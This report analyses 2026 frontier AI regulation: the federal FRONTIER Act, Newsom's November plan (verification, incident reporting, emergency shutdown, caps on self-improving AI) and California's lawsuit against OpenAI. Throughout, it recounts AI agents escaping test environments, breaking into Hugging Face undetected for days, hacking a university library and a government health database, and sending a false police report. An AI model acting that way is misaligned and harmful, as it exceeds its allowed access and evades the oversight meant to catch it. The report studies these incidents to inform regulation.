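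The bill would also require much more than SB 53 does. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would need an annual independent audit, and the very largest would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization. SB 53 has no equivalent to the bill's suspension power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order up to 90.

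The bill is looser in other respects. A developer would count as "large" only if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so a company with high revenue but a smaller AI budget could escape duties that it has in California. Federal officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even if cheaper models became dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

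The preemption is much narrower than it was in June. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but they could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside those three areas. The fate of the rest of SB 53 is less clear. The word "new" suggests existing duties might stand, but Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. The office's summary mentions no expiry date for the preemption.

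The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, now backs the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought it better than the draft but still opposed overriding state safeguards.

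The FRONTIER Act does better by Newsom's test than the June draft. It exceeds SB 53 on audits, incidents and enforcement, and the state rules it displaces are mostly on subjects it covers itself. But states still could not set stricter rules on those subjects. In November, Trahan proposed a revision that would preserve stronger state laws, so New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and California could adopt one.

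Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first. Democrats won both houses in November, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Since Trump has demanded a single federal standard, a bill that leaves stricter state laws in force may need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

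## The stricter template Newsom proposed in November 2026

On 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed a plan much stricter than SB 53. California would set minimum safety standards for AI companies, require them to undergo independent checks, and have the power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. He called the plan "a template for how we should be doing it federally as well" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

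These are recommendations from a state agency. They bind nobody until the Legislature turns them into law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

### The incidents and the September order

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they reached outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other advocacy groups joined, listed further cases from press reports. In these, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The police case involved a model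 from Anthropic, not OpenAI.

In early September Newsom signed two bills on outside checks. *SB 813* (California Legislature, 2026), which became law on 9 September, sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills, and that OpenAI had changed its position on California's bills that month.

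The two laws regulate the people who do the checking. On 18 September Newsom turned to whether developers should have to let them in. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to build bioweapons with AI, and agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on whether four changes to state law were feasible and would work:

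- placing verification organizations inside the labs of all large frontier developers;
- having those organizations verify the frameworks, reports and risk assessments that companies must already produce;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside tests of whether it works;
- making companies report a range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The order also gave the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying verification organizations. California may therefore have no certified organization until well into 2027, even if the Legislature quickly requires verification.

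### What the plan would add to SB 53

The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Rob Reich of Stanford, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, and Jason Goldman, the White House's first chief digital officer. The Governor of California's press release for the plan, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out the main proposals.

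The state would set minimum standards that all AI companies must follow. Companies could then no longer limit their legal risk under SB 53 by promising little in their own frameworks. Officials have yet to write the standards, so it is unclear how strict they would be.

Large frontier developers would remain a separate category under the plan, although "all AI companies" sounds much broader than SB 53. AVERI, the auditing group, said in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that the plan would put a company in that category if it invests enough in AI research, whatever its revenue. Under SB 53, a lab with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue can avoid the heaviest duties.

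Newsom's template would require companies to undergo independent testing and verification while they train, develop and deploy a model. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe any outside assessors they use. The timing matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a check just before public release would have come too late.

The plan lets the Legislature decide who chooses and pays the verifiers. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI pointed this out and found it encouraging. But if California let companies choose and pay their own verifiers, its law would have the weakness he had criticized in the Illinois law. Legislators are still learning about the pitfalls of AI evaluation, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

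Newsom's proposal would widen incident reporting. SB 53 defined incidents so narrowly that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack, and Newsom's order had asked for a definition that would cover the recent cases of lost control. Bullock said the proposal was very close to what he would have recommended, but warned that a lot would depend on the legislation's exact wording.

**Emergency shutdown.** Companies would need a verified plan for containing a model and, if necessary, shutting it down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Khari Johnson (2026) explained in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. SB 53 does not require such a plan or give the state this power.

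The Hugging Face attack shows the limits of a shutdown power. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later. Nobody can order an escaped model shut down without knowing that it has escaped. In a similar case, better monitoring during tests would help more than a kill switch, so verification is the more important of the two proposals.

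**Caps on self-improving AI.** The proposal would let the state limit "recursive self-improvement", which the governor's office defines as a model designing its own successor without human input. SB 53 has no such provision. Bullock described the proposal as a ban, but the press release describes a power to cap self-improvement, which officials could use strictly, loosely or not at all.

Read literally, the definition's phrase "without human input" would exclude a lab where AI did nearly all the work and a person approved each step. A company could stay outside the cap by keeping someone nominally in charge. The plan also calls for transparency about how companies automate their research, and AVERI wants verifiers' first priority to be monitoring steps towards self-improvement. That would give officials some warning before a model met the strict definition.

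### A template for Washington

When Newsom signed SB 53, he left room for a federal law that would be at least as strict but would stop states from going further. By November 2026 he was less accommodating. He asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or use it as a floor, not a ceiling, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), which summarized two releases from his office. The "or" leaves some doubt about whether he would accept a ceiling if Congress adopted the whole framework.

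Parts of this template suit the federal government better than a state. California can make a company publish a safety framework without taking anything away from people elsewhere, but if it ordered OpenAI to shut down a model, users in Ohio could also lose access because of a decision by officials they did not elect. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the US Secretary of Commerce.

Newsom answers that Washington has not acted. In his September order, he described federal action as "not forthcoming" and blamed the president and congressional leaders. This is a good reason for California to have an emergency power for now, but a weaker one for keeping it if Congress creates a federal power that works, because a company that had satisfied one government might then face a shutdown order from the other.

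### How people responded

The governor's office published a page of reactions the day after the release. It contains only praise, so it cannot show how widely people support the plan, but some supporters explain what they valued.

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, praised the proposals to put evaluators inside the labs and to let the state require corrective action. That state power would fix a defect Bullock had found in the June 2026 federal draft, under which a developer might have been able to ignore an auditor's criticism. AVERI liked the combination of government standards and independent checks. It argued that "Frontier AI is not waiting on the legislative calendar" and urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers.

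Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, called the plan a detailed roadmap but expected arguments over cost, timing and the division of power between the states and Washington.

The most important supporter was Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who will have to get the plan through the Legislature. He said California has the country's first frontier safety law but "does not yet have the strongest", and promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. His list did not include the cap on self-improving AI.

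On 7 December, the first day of the new session, Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs could devote to self-improving AI. Focal News reported that these companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every three months. Companies would report monthly on how they divide computing power between safety and new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the figures. Measuring computing power avoids some of the difficulty with the phrase "without human input", though officials would still have to decide which work counts as self-improvement. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that the legislation introduced that day included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI,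 safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

The companies' support for the September bills is weak evidence that they would accept all of the November plan, because those bills created a supply of approved checkers and the plan would force companies to use them. Their positions on a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of models every four months are better evidence. Curi reported that Anthropic backed that bill and OpenAI backed a narrower version, though she thought OpenAI might shift there too. The shutdown proposal may meet less resistance, since the leading labs were already working on ways to switch their models off.

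### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Two days before Newsom released the plan, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified.

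Only Bonta, as attorney general, can seek penalties under SB 53, yet he built his biggest AI safety case around older laws. That doesn't mean he thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53, since a plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over a breach of another statute, and he said in December that his office was monitoring compliance. But SB 53 created no liability for harm, and its reporting rule did not cover the attack. The older laws may not fill those gaps. Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that both claims rest on "novel, untested legal arguments".

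The complaint also accuses OpenAI of keeping information from the state. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Derek B. Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the company withheld "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are right, the attorney general was struggling to get by subpoena the kind of information that a wider reporting rule would require companies to send the state routinely.

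### Whether Newsom changed his mind

Newsom says he is "updating and strengthening" California's framework, which implies that SB 53 was a first step. Some evidence supports this. The law requires the Department of Technology to review its definitions every year. Independent evaluation was also under discussion from the start. Newsom's first expert group asked legislators to consider it in March 2025, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). Woodside defended SB 53 at the time as a way to gather evidence for later laws.

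But the evidence that led to the November plan came from outside SB 53. Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself, and OpenAI chose to make it public. The law was meant to show which further rules were necessary, but it did not cover the events that prompted the plan.

The plan can also be read as an admission that disclosure was not enough and a return to ideas Newsom had rejected. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described the September order as reviving parts of SB 1047. The table compares that bill with the November plan.

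| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Developers write their own, under a new state board | State sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Testing and verification from training to deployment |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | The same, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban on release among the main proposals |
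| Self-improving AI | No specific rule | State can cap it |

The plan is stricter than SB 1047 on audits and shutdown, but it does not flatly contradict Newsom's 2024 veto, because his main objection was to how the bill selected the models it covered. He also asked for rules based on evidence, and by September 2026 he had a good deal of it.

That defence is weaker for 2025, when legislators dropped SB 53's audits after negotiations that included Newsom's staff. The incidents explain why he now wants checks soon, but not why delaying the audits until 2030 wasn't cautious enough for him then.

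Newsom's veto of SB 1047 also blocked yearly audits that would have begun in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face attack. An audit might have exposed the flaws in OpenAI's test environment, but there is no way to know.

Newsom has not said SB 53 fell short, but his criticism of Trump comes close to saying so. He accused the president of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. SB 53 does more than that, but it still lets companies decide what to promise. The second reading therefore fits better. Disclosure was a defensible start, and Newsom is now asking for powers he had been willing to do without.

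Newsom's political ambitions may have influenced the timing. He is widely expected to run for president in 2028, and Curi noted that two possible rivals spoke out on AI in the week of his September order. Kamala Harris called for slowing advanced AI development, and Governor J.B. Pritzker promoted the Illinois law. A presidential campaign would help explain why Newsom launched a state plan in Washington and spent so much of the announcement attacking Trump. His ambitions don't affect whether independent verifiers would have noticed OpenAI's escaped agents before Hugging Face did.
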